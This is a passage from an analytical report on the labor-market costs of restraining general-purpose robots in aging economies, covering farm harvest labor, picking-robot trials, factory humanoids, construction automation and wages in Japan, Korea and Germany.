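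The loss of labor was also small. Drivers' average time on duty per trip fell by about 5%, which led to refused jobs and slower deliveries even though there was less freight to carry. By comparison, the 570,000 extra care workers Japan wants by 2040 are about a fifth of the total it will need. A shortage that large, four times the loss in trucking, would probably do more than four times the damage, because firms make the easiest adjustments first.

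Trucking and construction firms had five years' notice of the cap, and many trucking firms used the time to arrange fuller loads. Limits on general-purpose robots would likewise do less harm if announced well in advance than if imposed suddenly, because firms could prepare. But notice only helps when those who have to change would themselves be worse off if they didn't. Shippers had the same five years and still kept drivers waiting as long as before.

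The caps were also meant to help the workers whose hours they cut, so drivers gained part of what customers lost, in the form of time at home. Restraining robots wouldn't shorten anyone's working day. It might raise pay by keeping workers scarce, but it would also leave them doing the lifting and the night shifts. Most employers have never used the machines it would withhold, so they would feel no sudden loss and might do less to prepare.

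Violations would matter more for restraint on general-purpose robots than they did for trucking. Even when many firms break an overtime cap, drivers at the other firms get more rest. But a few large violators in the AI supply chain, each short of workers and with a good commercial reason to cheat, could undo most of the safety benefit of restraint.

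## What do aging farms stand to gain from robots?

Japan's overtime cap cut truck drivers' average time on duty by about 5%. Its farms have lost a far larger share of their labor, though over a longer period. In 2000 Japan had 2.4 million core farmers, people whose main job is working on their own household's farm. By 2025 it had 1.04 million, according to a white paper from its agriculture ministry, MAFF. *Japan's Agricultural Workforce Drops Below 1 Million* reports that the number fell to 986,600 in 2026.

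### How old the farmers are

Each government counts farmers in its own way, so these figures are a poor basis for ranking countries.

| | Group | Number | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2025 | Core farmers | 1.04 million | 70% are 65 or older |
| South Korea, 2025 | Members of farming, fishing and forestry households | 2.58 million | 51% are 65 or older |
| European Union, 2020 | Farm managers | 9.1 million | 58% are 55 or older |
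| China, 2016 | People working in agriculture | 314 million | 34% are 55 or older |

The Korean figures come from Xinhua's *Number of S. Korea's farming households rises in 2025* (2026). The rise in its title is misleading, because the census takers found households that earlier surveys had missed. Heads of Korean farms are 67.7 years old on average, and only 5.5% are under 50, according to *농림어가 절반 65세 이상…농가 경영주 평균 67.7세* (김, 2026).

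Japan's core farmers average 67.7 years old, slightly less than in 2020, but only because so many of the oldest stopped farming. The number under 50 also fell between 2020 and 2025. In 2025, 315,000 core farmers were under 65. If nobody joined or left early, they would be the only ones under 75 in 2035. About 9,000 people under 50 start working on a family farm or set up their own each year, which would add about 90,000 over the decade if that rate continued.

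### Retiring owners

Robots would help farms much more with a shortage of workers than with owners who retire with nobody to take over. Japan's agriculture ministry reports that fewer than 30% of the country's farms have found a successor to take charge within five years. A robot can pick cabbages, but somebody still has to own the land, borrow money, choose the crops and find buyers.

Heirs are scarce partly because small farms pay so little. In Korea, 74% of farms sold less than 10 million won (about $7,000) of produce in a year, according to 이데일리's *농림어가 인구 절반이 65세 이상…농가 74% 연 판매액 1000만원 미만* (2026). KREI (2026), a Korean government research institute, found that farming provided only 21% of the average farm household's income. A daughter with an office job in Daegu is unlikely to leave it for so little money. A farm with $7,000 in sales also can't pay for a robot. Some city people move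 out to farm, but the largest age group among them is people in their sixties, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's return-to-farm households rebound in 2025* (2026).

Robots could still help older farmers put off retirement. A 78-year-old who can no longer lift crates or mow the steep banks between rice terraces might farm for several more years if a machine did those jobs. Nobody seems to have estimated how much land this would keep in use.

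### Harvest hands

The second problem is finding enough people for a few weeks of picking, and many countries solve it with foreign workers. Germany's farms employed about 275,000 seasonal workers in the year before the pandemic, nearly 30% of their workforce, and most came from Romania and Poland. Italian farms had about 370,000 foreign workers, according to Coldiretti, the country's main farmers' lobby. Korea allotted its farms and fisheries about 96,000 places for seasonal workers in 2025. Japan's farms employed 64,826 foreign workers that year, about one in eight of their employees.

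When borders closed in March 2020, Germany briefly banned seasonal workers from entering. Officials set up websites to match farms with local people and offered financial incentives, but *Seasonal workers wanted! Germany’s seasonal labour migration regime and the COVID-19 pandemic* concludes that these measures brought in no significant number of local workers. Within about a week the government agreed to let in 80,000 people over two months, many of them by chartered plane. Germany's asparagus harvest was about a tenth smaller than in 2019, though closed restaurants had also reduced demand. In Spain, strawberry growers around Huelva expected about 17,000 women from Morocco, but only about 7,000 arrived before the border closed. Korea received almost no seasonal workers that year.

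Japan let trainees already in the country stay on, and the number of foreign farm workers there rose from 35,500 in 2019 to 43,600 in 2022. Governments made exceptions so quickly that 2020 is a poor guide to what a lasting loss of migrants would do. But it does suggest that local people won't fill the gap within one season at the wages farms were offering.

### Why wheat is easy and strawberries are hard

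Farmers already use machines for much of their work. Nearly all of these are specialized machines, which restraints on general-purpose robots would not affect. Harvesters for grain, beans and cotton came onto the market between the 1930s and the 1960s, according to Choices, an American magazine on farm economics. Robots milk cows, drones spray fields, and satellite signals steer tractors. Growing a tenth of a hectare of rice in Japan took about 118 hours of work in 1970 and takes about 22 now.

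The economist Philip Martin writes in a paper for the Center for Immigration Studies (2024), a think tank that campaigns for less immigration, that a harvest is easier to mechanize if the crop can be taken all at once rather than picked selectively, and if it will be processed rather than eaten fresh. Wheat meets both conditions, since a whole field ripens together and bruising the grain doesn't matter. A strawberry plant fruits for weeks, so pickers have to find the ripe berries under the leaves and leave the unripe ones, without squashing any. American farms that grow fruit, vegetables and nursery plants are a sixth of the country's farm employers, but they accounted for half of all spending on farm labor in 2017.

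### Robots among the fruit

Recent tests of picking robots have gone fairly well, but the machines are still slow.

| Crop and setting | Successful attempts | Time per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Apples, orchards, 2024 | 80% | 6.0 seconds, using two arms |
| Apples, orchards, 2025 | 80% | 7.5 seconds for each of two arms |
| Blueberries, field, 2026 | 92% | not reported for the whole robot |
| Bell peppers, indoors, 2026 | 64% | 69 seconds |

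The 2025 apple trial is the most informative because it took place in commercial-style orchards in Washington State and covered 1,738 attempts. If its arms don't have to wait for each other, the robot in *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (2026) makes an attempt every 3.8 seconds and, at 80% success, picks an apple every 4.7 seconds. A year earlier, the two-armed robot in *Advancement and Field Evaluation of a Dual-arm Apple Harvesting Robot* (2025) needed about 7.5 seconds per picked apple. Speed has improved without a gain in accuracy, although the robot can try again for an apple it fails to pick. The newer robot needed a tractor to tow it and an operator to line it up at each stop, and it tried only for apples within its reach.

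The blueberry result in *CLASP* (2026) comes from only 25 attempts. Its gripper, tested separately from the robot's vision and steering, picked 32 berries a minute, compared with 55 for a person. More of the gripper's berries were unripe than the person's, so it picked ripe fruit at only 53% of the human rate. The pepper robot in *Vision-guided Autonomous Dual-arm Extraction Robot for Bell Pepper Harvesting* (2026) worked on real peppers hung from artificial plants. Of its 17 failures, 13 happened because the cutter just missed the stem.

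None of these tests gives a cost per kilo. *A Strawberry Harvesting Tool with Minimal Footprint* (2025) comes closest, arguing that a robot taking 6 seconds per strawberry would match a human picker if it worked 20 hours a day. The prototype met that target indoors, at 5.6 seconds, but the target assumes a person who picks a strawberry every 1.2 seconds for only four hours a day. If she worked another four hours at half that speed, the robot would have to pick one every 4 seconds to match her. The calculation also compares only the amount of fruit picked and leaves out the price of the robot.

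### A machine for one month of the year

All these robots are specialized, and for now specialized designs seem to work better. *HarvestPoint-ACT* (2026) compares a method built for fruit picking with four versions of general robot-learning software, on a mock tree with artificial fruit. The general software usually reached the right fruit but never both picked it and put it in the bin. The purpose-built method succeeded 88% of the time, at 21.5 seconds per fruit. The test used only four arrangements of fruit and none of the largest robot models, so it is weak evidence about what general software will do in 2030. Still, the first robots to pick fruit commercially will probably be specialized ones that restraints on general-purpose robots wouldn't cover.

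General-purpose robots have a different advantage on farms: they could work all year. Suppose a picking robot costs €100,000 and lasts five years, or €20,000 a year. If it can pick only one crop, for six weeks a year, it costs about €3,300 per week of work. A picker on Germany's minimum wage of €13.90 an hour earns about €700 in a 50-hour week, so the robot has to replace nearly five people to break even. If it can also prune, weed, pack and pick other crops for 40 weeks a year, it costs €500 a week and has to replace less than one.

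The same flexibility could subject the robot to restrictions on general-purpose robots, even if it started as an apple picker and gained its other skills through software updates. Banning such updates would take away much of what makes the robot affordable, especially for a small farm with several crops.

### When American growers lost their Mexican workers

From 1942, the bracero program brought Mexicans to American farms for seasonal work, nearly half a million a year at its height. The US government ended the program in 1964, deliberately removing a large share of the country's farm workforce, to raise the wages and employment of American farm workers.

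*Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2018) tested whether the policy worked. It used wage and employment records from government archives to compare states that had relied on braceros to different degrees. In six states, braceros had made up more than 20% of seasonal farm workers, and those states lost about a third of their seasonal workforce. If the policy had worked, wages there should have risen faster than in other states.

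Farm wages rose no faster in those six states than elsewhere. Between 1964 and 1969, they rose about 14% both there and in states that had few braceros, and about 21% in states that had none, according to NBER's *The Effects of Excluding Low-Skill Foreign Workers* (2017). The number of American seasonal workers didn't rise noticeably either. In a simple model where growers can't change their methods or crops, losing a third of the workers would raise wages by about 13%, but the data rule out an effect that large.

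Growers had found other ways to cope. A machine for harvesting tomatoes had been on sale since the late 1950s and roughly doubled what each worker could harvest, but few growers used it while they had braceros. After losing the braceros, California's tomato growers adopted it almost at once. There was no similar jump in Ohio, where growers had hardly used braceros. Cotton and sugar beet growers in the affected states also mechanized faster. No comparable machine existed for asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery or pickling cucumbers, and production of these crops in the affected states fell and stayed down relative to other states.

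Inventors responded too. San (2020), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, used a text search to match patents to crops and found that patents rose sharply for more than fifteen years for the crops that had relied most on braceros. Farm owners still lost out, since farm values fell more in the counties that had depended on braceros.

### If growers can't have the machines either

Restraining robots would make it harder for growers to mechanize as California's tomato growers did. The best guide to the likely result is what happened to crops that had no machines in 1964. According to Working Immigrants' *Melons, pickles and post-Bracero employer response* (2017), the economist Donald Wise estimated that the end of the Bracero program cut winter melon production by 23% and raised melon workers' wages by 67%. More Americans took the work, but total employment fell by 22%. Prices rose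 by only 6%.

Those figures may be unreliable because they come from a blog's summary of an old dissertation. They also seem to conflict with the finding that wages didn't rise, but both could be right. Melon growing was a small part of any state's farm work, so a jump in melon pickers' pay might hardly show in a statewide average. A small rise in prices also makes sense if pickers' wages were around a tenth of what buyers paid.

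Growers could still buy specialized machines under restraint, so they would lose less than if they had no machines. Restraint might even speed up the invention of specialized machines, as the loss of the braceros did. But a better apple picker depends on cheap arms, cameras and learning software, and companies developing general-purpose robots now fund much of the work on all three. If restraint shrank that industry, specialized pickers might arrive later too.

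People have opposed farm machines before. In 1979, opponents sued the University of California for spending public money on the tomato harvester, as Choices' *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce* recounts.

### Land and food

Most of the farmers who are leaving grow very little, so their loss threatens the food supply less than their numbers suggest. In Japan, farms where nobody under 65 works regularly, or where farming isn't the main source of income, make up 72.5% of all farms but only 30% of the farmland. Neighbors and companies take over much of the land. Between 2025 and 2026 the number of Japanese farms fell by 4.4% while the average farm grew by 5.6%, so the total area in use barely changed. But those figures come from a single year's survey, and Japan has lost about 30% of its farmland since 1961, partly to housing. To speed up the transfer of land, Korea's government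 plans to raise public purchases of farmland from 3,000 to 6,220 hectares under its 2027 budget (Lim, 2026, *South Korea doubles farmland acquisition plans to address ageing farmer population*). Even the larger figure is only about 0.4% of the country's farmland.

Companies and other group-run farms now account for 42% of Japan's farm sales. Their managers are younger, averaging 58.4 among the companies surveyed for the Japan Agricultural Corporations Association's *2025年版 農業法人白書* (2026). But taking over neighbors' fields one by one leaves a company's land split into 29 separate blocks on average. Rice-growing companies also made an operating loss of about 12% of sales between 2020 and 2024, according to MAFF, although operating figures generally leave out subsidies. 鯉渕 and 山中 (2026) conclude that Japan can maintain its farm output only if farms keep getting bigger and more productive.

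Bigger farms work best on flat land, where large machines can do nearly everything. General-purpose robots might make the most difference on terraced hillsides, because a small machine with legs and hands could work where a combine can't reach. Without such robots, more of that land would probably go idle. The loss of food would be modest, but terraces also hold back floodwater and keep villages inhabited.

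Food security depends mostly on crops that people no longer pick by hand, so a shortage of strawberry pickers wouldn't leave anyone hungry. Japan produces only about 38% of the calories it consumes, and rice, its most important home-grown source, needs little hand labor. A small shortfall in a staple can still hurt shoppers. In the spring of 2025, rice in Japan cost about twice as much as a year earlier after a hot summer had damaged the 2023 crop, but general-purpose robots wouldn't have prevented the heat damage.

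A country that lacks pickers can import more fruit and vegetables, or its growers can switch to crops that machines harvest. Either would limit the rise in prices. The losses would fall mainly on growers of hand-picked crops, the towns around them, and shoppers who want local strawberries.

### The pickers' own interests

Migrant pickers would gain from restraint for as long as farms kept growing the crops they pick. If Germany's 275,000 seasonal workers each earned €700 a week for ten weeks, they would make about €1.9 billion a year before deductions. The economists John Gibson and David McKenzie found that seasonal farm work in New Zealand raised the incomes of participating households in Tonga and Vanuatu by about 30%, more than most aid projects achieve. Robots that replaced such workers would save money for growers and shoppers in rich countries, but families in much poorer countries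 would lose income.

That makes the global cost of restraining farm robots smaller than the cost to Germany or Japan. But the supply of pickers may not last. Poland and Romania are aging too, and as wages there catch up with Germany's, fewer people will want to spend the spring cutting asparagus in Germany. German growers were complaining of a worsening shortage of seasonal workers even before the pandemic.

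## Do factories and building sites need general-purpose robots?

Fruit growers still lack a robot that can replace a picker cheaply, but carmakers have used robots since the 1960s. Restraining general-purpose robots would still let factories keep their specialized robots and buy more, so manufacturers would lose only what general-purpose robots could add. Builders have few robots of any kind and might lose much more.

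### Five million specialized robots

The world's factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. Most are arms that stay in one place and weld, lift or assemble. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, nearly forty times the number of humanoids made that year.

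| | Industrial robots per 10,000 factory employees, 2025 | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,066 | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | 469 | just under 25,000 | −8% |
| Japan | 452 | 36,219 | −19% |
| China | 193 | 354,000 | +20% |
| World | 152 | over 600,000 | +11% |

The densities in the first column come from Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026). China has the most robots in total. Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*, counted 2.03 million there at the end of 2024, compared with about 450,000 in Japan and 820,000 in all of Europe.

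The densities don't reliably show change over time. IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* put Korea at 1,220 for 2024, which would imply that its density fell by an eighth in a year when Korean factories installed 30,000 new robots. IFR also calls the world figure of 152 a record, although Müller had given 177 for the year before. IFR has presumably revised its counts of factory workers. China's density is now based on employment data from a national economic census, according to Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur*.

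China could more than double its stock of robots before it reached Germany's density, and Germany could do the same before it reached Korea's. Neither would need general-purpose robots to do so. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that IFR expects Chinese demand to grow by 5% to 10% a year until 2029, partly because of labor shortages. In 2025, installations grew fastest in metalworking and machinery, at 44%.

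The drop in robot purchases by factories in Japan and Germany is harder to interpret, because both countries are short of workers. Weak car sales explain some of the drop, since carmakers are among the biggest customers. Factories there may also have automated most of the jobs that suit a fixed arm. If so, general-purpose robots would matter more to them than their high robot densities suggest.

### How aging brings robots into factories

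Korea, Germany and Japan have so many robots partly because they are aging, as the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo argue in *Demographics and Automation* (2021). In their model, making a product consists of many tasks. Machines exist for some of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. A firm gives a task to a machine when

*W* / *A* > *P*,

where *W* is what a worker costs per hour, *P* is what the machine costs per hour, and *A* is how much the worker gets done compared with the machine. If a worker costs €45 an hour and works two and a half times as fast as the robot, the robot is worth using at anything below €18 an hour.

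The model makes the simplifying assumption that people aged 21 to 55 do all the production work and older people do support jobs such as clerical work. In American census data, the share of workers in blue-collar jobs does drop sharply from around age 50 or 55. As a population ages, production workers become scarce and their wages rise, so firms use existing machines in more places. Inventors also stand to earn more from machines for tasks that have never been automated, so machines become able to do more tasks over time. Restraining general-purpose robots would prevent some of these new tasks from being automated, but it wouldn't affect the tasks machines can already do.

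Acemoglu and Restrepo tested whether aging countries adopt more robots, using data from 60 countries between 1993 and 2014. They measured aging by the expected change, from 1990 to 2025, in the ratio of people over 55 to people aged 21 to 55. Where that ratio was expected to rise by an extra 20 percentage points, roughly the difference between Germany and the United States, factories and other industrial employers added about three more robots per thousand workers. That accounts for half of Germany's lead over the United States in robot adoption. Aging alone explains about 35% of the variation in robot adoption between countries. The figure given in the paper's introduction is "close to a half", which seems to be the share after adding controls for region.

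Countries with many robots might attract fewer immigrants and so age faster, in which case robots would be causing aging. To address this, the researchers predicted aging from birth rates between 1950 and 1985 and got almost the same result. They also found no link between aging and purchases of computers or hand-operated machine tools, so aging countries weren't just buying more equipment of every kind. But the sample leaves out Japan, the country with the oldest population, because IFR changed what it counted as a robot there.

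Evidence from inside the United States is weaker. According to the birth-rate method, an extra 10 points of aging made a local area 6.5 percentage points more likely to have a firm that installs robots, compared with an average chance of 20%. A plain comparison of areas, with the same controls, gives only 1.5 percentage points.

Aging increased robot use most in industries that employ many middle-aged workers and have tasks that suit robots. Cars, electronics, machinery and chemicals have the most such tasks. In the industries best suited to automation, aging also raised output per worker and reduced labor's share of income. Construction relies on middle-aged workers as much as heavy industry does, but few of its tasks suit the robots now on sale. A shortage of bricklayers makes a bricklaying robot more valuable, but the robot may still be too hard to build.

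### Humanoids on the factory floor

Robots weld most of a modern car's body, but people still fit most of the cables, seats and trim, and they carry parts to the robots and load them. Trials of general-purpose robots have mostly involved this carrying and loading. Process Online's *IFR predicts the top five global robotics trends for 2026* lists "Humanoids to prove reliability and efficiency" as one of the trends, which implies that humanoids hadn't yet done so.

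Independent measurements are rare, so the figures below come from the robots' makers or their customers.

| Robot and site | Task | Speed | Reliability and hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 at BMW, South Carolina, 2025 | Loading metal parts for welding | Target of 37 seconds per load | Target of 99% correct placement; about 1,250 hours in all |
| Digit at a GXO warehouse, Georgia, 2024–25 | Moving bins from carts to a conveyor | 100,000 bins in about 17 months | Worked in an area closed to people |
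| HMND 01 at Siemens, Erlangen, 2026 | Moving bins | 60 an hour | Over 90% success; ran for more than 8 hours |
| Xiaomi's humanoid at its car plant, 2026 | Placing nuts for fastening | Kept up with a 76-second cycle | 90.2% success over 3 hours |
| Walker S2 from UBTech, early 2026 | Stacking boxes and checking quality | 30% to 50% of a person's output | Changes its own battery |

The BMW trial is the best documented. According to BMW, the robot worked ten-hour shifts on weekdays and helped to build more than 30,000 cars, handling over 90,000 parts. Fortune reported in April 2025 that only one robot worked there at a time, so the trial was small. The robot ran for 1,250 hours, about what one full-time worker does in seven months. At the target cycle of 84 seconds per car, 30,000 cars would take 700 hours. The robot may have spent the rest of the time waiting for the line or for a human to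 reset it.

The warehouse total of 100,000 bins is also modest, since one person moving a bin every 20 seconds would reach it in about 14 weeks. At the same pace, a person in Erlangen would move 180 bins an hour. The robot's rate is a third of that, which fits UBTech's estimate of 30% to 50%. A 90% success rate also means about six failed attempts an hour. If the robot can simply try again, each failure takes a few seconds, but if a person has to walk over and help, the factory saves very little.

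In December 2025, the battery maker CATL reported much better results from its own humanoids, which it said plugged in battery connectors as fast as skilled workers and succeeded more than 99% of the time. Nobody outside the company seems to have checked this, but it is believable for a single well-rehearsed task, and robot software has kept improving since these trials.

A slow robot can still pay for itself. If a worker costs €45 an hour and a robot gets 40% as much done, an hour of the robot's work is worth €18. Over five years at 4,000 hours a year, that comes to €360,000, far more than most humanoids cost. If the robot worked only as many hours a year as BMW's did, the figure would be about €120,000. Having one person watch every five robots would cost €9 per robot-hour, which halves the value of the robots' work. A factory manager should therefore probably care less about a humanoid's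 speed than about how often somebody has to help it.

Large manufacturers do not expect humanoids to do skilled assembly soon. Hyundai plans to have Atlas, a humanoid made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, sort parts at its Georgia plant from 2028 and start assembling components by 2030. Restraining humanoids until 2030 would therefore mostly delay their use for carrying and sorting parts.

### What restraint would take from factories

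By a rough calculation, general-purpose robots could fill a third of the gap that Japan's shrinking working-age population could leave in its factories by 2040. Japan has about 10 million factory employees, judging by IFR's figures. In American manufacturing, about a tenth of employees move materials. If the Japanese share is similar and general-purpose robots took over half of that work, they would do the work of about 500,000 people, or 5% of the factory workforce. Japan's working-age population is expected to fall 15% by 2040, and if factories lose workers in proportion, they will have about 1.5 million fewer.

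That third is probably an upper limit if humanoids only do carrying work, because specialized machines such as driverless carts and conveyors could do much of it. The estimate would be too low if humanoids also learned to fit cables and trim during the 2030s. Car factories would gain most from that, and Korea, Japan and Germany all depend heavily on car exports.

Small manufacturers might lose more from restraint than large ones. A carmaker can spend months setting up a welding line because it will make the same model for years, but a workshop that makes 50 brackets on Monday and 200 hinges on Tuesday cannot. Müller notes that the share of companies using robots is still small, and that firms often can't find engineers to design and install the whole system around a robot. A general-purpose robot that learned a new job from an instruction would remove much of that work.

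But the same software can also run a fixed arm. IFR reports that easier programming and system integration are making robots cheaper to install and opening the market to new customers. An arm bolted to a workbench isn't mobile, so it doesn't count as a general-purpose robot. If a rule restricted only mobile machines, the workshop could keep its arm, and the owner would just have to bring the brackets to it. The workshop could lose both the arm and the mobile robot if the rule restricted their software.

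Specialized machines could probably provide most of the labor savings that factories in these countries will need by 2040. Restraining general-purpose robots would also improve safety more in factories than in nursing homes for the same loss of labor, because some factories are part of the AI supply chain.

### Why building sites have so few robots

Work reaches a factory robot in the same position every time, whereas a robot on a building site has to move to the work. It has to locate itself in a building that changes from day to day, cross a floor covered in cables and offcuts, and allow for a wall that is two centimeters from its position in the drawings. Rain, dust and poor light interfere with its sensors. Several subcontractors may be working in the same room, so it must also avoid hitting people. When it finishes, somebody has to carry it up to the next floor and set it up again.

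Setup time can cancel out a machine's speed. Tomorobo, a Japanese robot that ties reinforcing bars with wire before workers pour the concrete, takes only two or three seconds per crossing. It rolls along the bars of a flat slab, but it can't do walls or columns, and workers have to place the bars and move the robot from row to row. Suppose tying takes a fifth of a crew's hours, half the ties are on flat slabs, and the robot does 80% of those. It would save the crew 8% of its hours, minus the time spent moving the robot. That would ease the strain on workers' backs, but it wouldn't make crews much smaller.

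Automation has gone further in earthmoving because the work resembles factory work. At the Naruse Dam in northern Japan, the contractor Kajima has used as many as 14 specialized driverless machines, including bulldozers, dump trucks and rollers, with a handful of people overseeing them from a control room. The machines spread and flatten the same material, layer after layer, in an area that Kajima can close to people. Japanese contractors have also operated diggers, another specialized machine, by remote control since the 1990s, when the volcano Mount Unzen made it too dangerous for drivers to sit in them.

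Japan's transport ministry is relying mainly on such equipment. Its 2024 plan, i-Construction 2.0, aims to cut the labor needed on construction sites by at least 30% by fiscal 2040. The plan combines automatic and remotely operated machinery, better sharing of design data, and more factory-made parts, none of which requires a humanoid. But it mostly concerns public works such as dams, roads and river banks, and civil engineering makes up only about a third of Japan's construction spending.

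### An aging building trade

Japan had 4.77 million construction workers in 2024, down from 6.85 million in 1997. About 37% were 55 or older, and only 12% were under 30. Korean construction workers were 51.8 years old on average in a 2024 survey by their mutual aid association, and had typically entered the trade at 39. About one in seven was a foreigner, a far higher share than in the overall Korean workforce. In Germany, roughly a quarter of construction workers are over 55. German builders can recruit from the rest of the European Union, so they need robots the least of the three.

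If everyone in Japan's construction industry who was 55 or older in 2024 has left by 2040, and young people keep joining at the recent rate, the workforce will shrink by about a million, or 22%. Saving 30% of labor across the whole industry would more than make up for that loss. Saving 30% only in civil engineering would free about 480,000 workers, a little under half of the loss, if civil engineering's share of workers matches its share of spending. These estimates exclude people who join or leave in mid-career, and Japan may build less as its population falls.

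The other half would have to come from work on buildings. Builders could do more of this work in factories, where specialized robots can help. Some Japanese house makers assemble most of a home indoors and bolt the modules together in a day, but only about one new home in eight in Japan is prefabricated. Specialized robots can also drill ceilings or weld steel columns, though each does one step in a long sequence. A machine with hands and legs would be most useful for the steps in between, such as threading pipes through a wall or fitting a door into a slightly crooked frame.

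In 2018, Japan's national research institute AIST showed a humanoid robot, HRP-5P, picking up a sheet of plasterboard, carrying it to a wall and screwing it on. The robot worked slowly, in a mock-up of a house. The job is much harder on a real site, where the robot would work beside electricians and boards would need cutting to fit. Factory trials suggest that robots still make too many mistakes even in far tidier places.

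Repairs to old buildings are even harder to automate with specialized machines, because an existing bathroom can't be prefabricated in a factory. In Germany, the economic institute DIW finds that well over half of spending on housing construction goes to existing homes. Work on old infrastructure looks slightly easier to automate. Since 2024 the railway company JR West has used a truck-mounted machine with two arms and a camera-equipped head to trim trees and paint the supports above its tracks. An operator directs it from the truck, and the company expects it to cut the number of workers needed by about 30%. The machine accepts different tools, which makes it nearly a general-purpose robot, so restraint might cover it.

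Specialized machines could supply nearly all of the savings Japan hopes for by 2040 in building new roads and dams and, with help from prefabrication, some of the savings in new buildings. In repair work, most of any large saving would depend on general-purpose robots, which will probably be ready for work in cramped bathrooms years after they are ready for car plants. Delaying these robots until 2035 would therefore hurt builders very little, but a delay until 2045 could hurt them more than manufacturers, because today's 50-year-old plumbers will have retired by then.

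## Do labor shortages call for robots or for higher wages?

A builder who can't find a plumber at ¥2,000 an hour might find one at ¥3,000. This is why many economists distrust the word "shortage". If employers could fill their vacancies by raising wages, a shortage may only mean that they, or the governments that fund them, won't pay more. In that case, restraining general-purpose robots would remove one way of getting the work done, but employers could still offer higher wages.

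### How a raise ends a shortage

Suppose the nursing homes in a town pay care workers ¥1,500 an hour. They want 100 workers at that wage, but only 80 people want the job. Each extra ¥100 attracts four more people and leads the homes to give up one post. At ¥1,900, 96 people want the job and the homes want 96 workers, so the shortage is over. The raise has filled 16 of the 20 vacancies, and the homes have dropped the other four because they decided those posts weren't worth the money.

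Wages respond to vacancies. Japan Labor Issues (2025), which summarizes the health ministry's 2024 white paper on labor shortages, reports that they respond more strongly in Japan, Germany and Britain than in the United States. Employers also cut job openings. In Japan, openings fell 4.1% in fiscal 2025 as higher minimum wages, rising prices and labor-saving measures slowed hiring, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Job Availability Down for 3rd Year in FY 2025* (2026).

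But the raise increases the homes' hourly wage bill from ¥120,000 to ¥182,400. Only ¥30,400 of the increase pays the 16 new workers, and the other ¥32,000 goes to the 80 people who already worked there.

### Employers with power over pay

A large employer may prefer vacancies to giving everyone a raise. Suppose a nursing home is the only one within commuting distance and employs 20 people at ¥1,500 an hour. Another worker would come for ¥1,550, and her work would be worth ¥2,000 an hour to the home. But if the home has to pay everyone the same, hiring her costs ¥2,550 an hour, because it must pay her wage plus an extra ¥50 to each of the other 20. So the home leaves the post empty and complains that nobody will take it at ¥1,500, which is true.

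Economists call this monopsony power. The home would rather rent a robot for ¥1,900 an hour than hire her for ¥1,550, because hiring her would mean raising the pay of its other workers too. Some of the demand for robots may therefore come from employers who want to avoid a general raise. A minimum wage of ¥1,550 would solve the problem, because the home would then have to pay all its workers at least that much whether or not it hired her.

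Evidence is mixed on how much power care employers have over wages. Douglas Staiger, Joanne Spetz and Ciaran Phibbs studied a change in nurses' pay at American veterans' hospitals and found in 2010 that a 10% raise brought in only about 1% more nursing labor in the short run, which suggests a lot of power. In 2014, Jordan Matsudaira found almost none at Californian nursing homes, which hired more aides to meet a new staffing rule without having to raise pay. His result is probably the better guide to care homes in Japanese cities, where care workers have plenty of other options. Those who leave health and welfare go mostly to shops, factories, hotels and restaurants, according to *Aging and Wages of Long-term Care Workers*. A village with one nursing home may be closer to the case of the veterans' hospitals.

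### Prices set by the state

Care providers in Japan can't raise their prices to pay staff more. Kondo (2019), in *Impact of Increased Long-Term Care Insurance Payments on Employment and Wages*, explains that the government sets prices by deciding how many units each service is worth and how many yen providers get per unit. Users typically pay 10% of the price, and long-term care insurance pays the rest. The government revises the price schedule every three years.

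Hanaoka (2015) traces the care shortage to this delay. When other employers raise wages between revisions, care providers can't keep up. In fiscal 2008, Japan had 2.20 openings for every applicant for a care job. A year later, during a recession, it had 1.33, though old people needed no less help. By fiscal 2024 the ratio was 4.08, compared with 1.14 for all jobs, according to the health ministry. In a survey that year, 46% of providers said the fees were too low for them to pay enough to recruit and keep staff.

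So the nursing homes in the first example couldn't raise pay from ¥1,500 to ¥1,900 by themselves. In care, whether to end a shortage by raising pay is mostly a decision about taxes, insurance premiums and user charges.

### When every employer is short of people

The main reply to the economists is that higher wages in one industry usually draw workers from another. If the whole workforce is shrinking, some employers will still be short of workers.

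If only care employers raised pay, other employers would lose few additional workers. Japan's economy ministry expects the country's workforce to fall from 67.1 million in 2022 to 63.0 million in 2040. If the number of care workers stayed the same, all other employers would lose 6.2% of their workers. If higher pay attracted the 570,000 extra care workers Japan wants, other employers would lose 7.1%. Many of the extra care workers would come from jobs that customers could do without, such as staffing a third convenience store on the same street.

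But other industries are short of workers too. Recruit Works Institute, a Japanese think tank, puts the national shortage at 11 million workers in 2040, with care 25% below what it needs, driving 24% and construction 22%. The forecast assumes that demand for labor stays at its current level, as The Asia Business Daily's *Japan to Face Labor Shortage of 11 Million by 2040* points out, so it overstates the number of jobs that will stand empty. If builders' wages rise, new apartments will cost more, people will order fewer of them, and the vacancies will disappear because those apartments won't be built.

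People in remote places are likely to lose services first. A home helper who drives 40 minutes between clients costs more per visit than one who walks between them, and a shop with 200 customers can't match city wages. Japan's economy ministry estimates that if care, medical services and shops withdraw from depopulated areas, the country's real GDP in fiscal 2040 could be ¥76 trillion lower than otherwise, according to Jiji Press' *Service Shortages to Dent Japan FY ’40 GDP by 76 T. Yen* (2025).

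The white paper gives some evidence that this shortage is different from earlier ones. Japan also ran short of workers in the early 1970s and around 1990, but those shortages came with economic booms and ended when the booms did. The present one began in the 2010s, and the white paper calls it "long-lasting and persistent". In 2023, employers filled the smallest share of their full-time openings in half a century.

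### Too many office workers, too few factory workers

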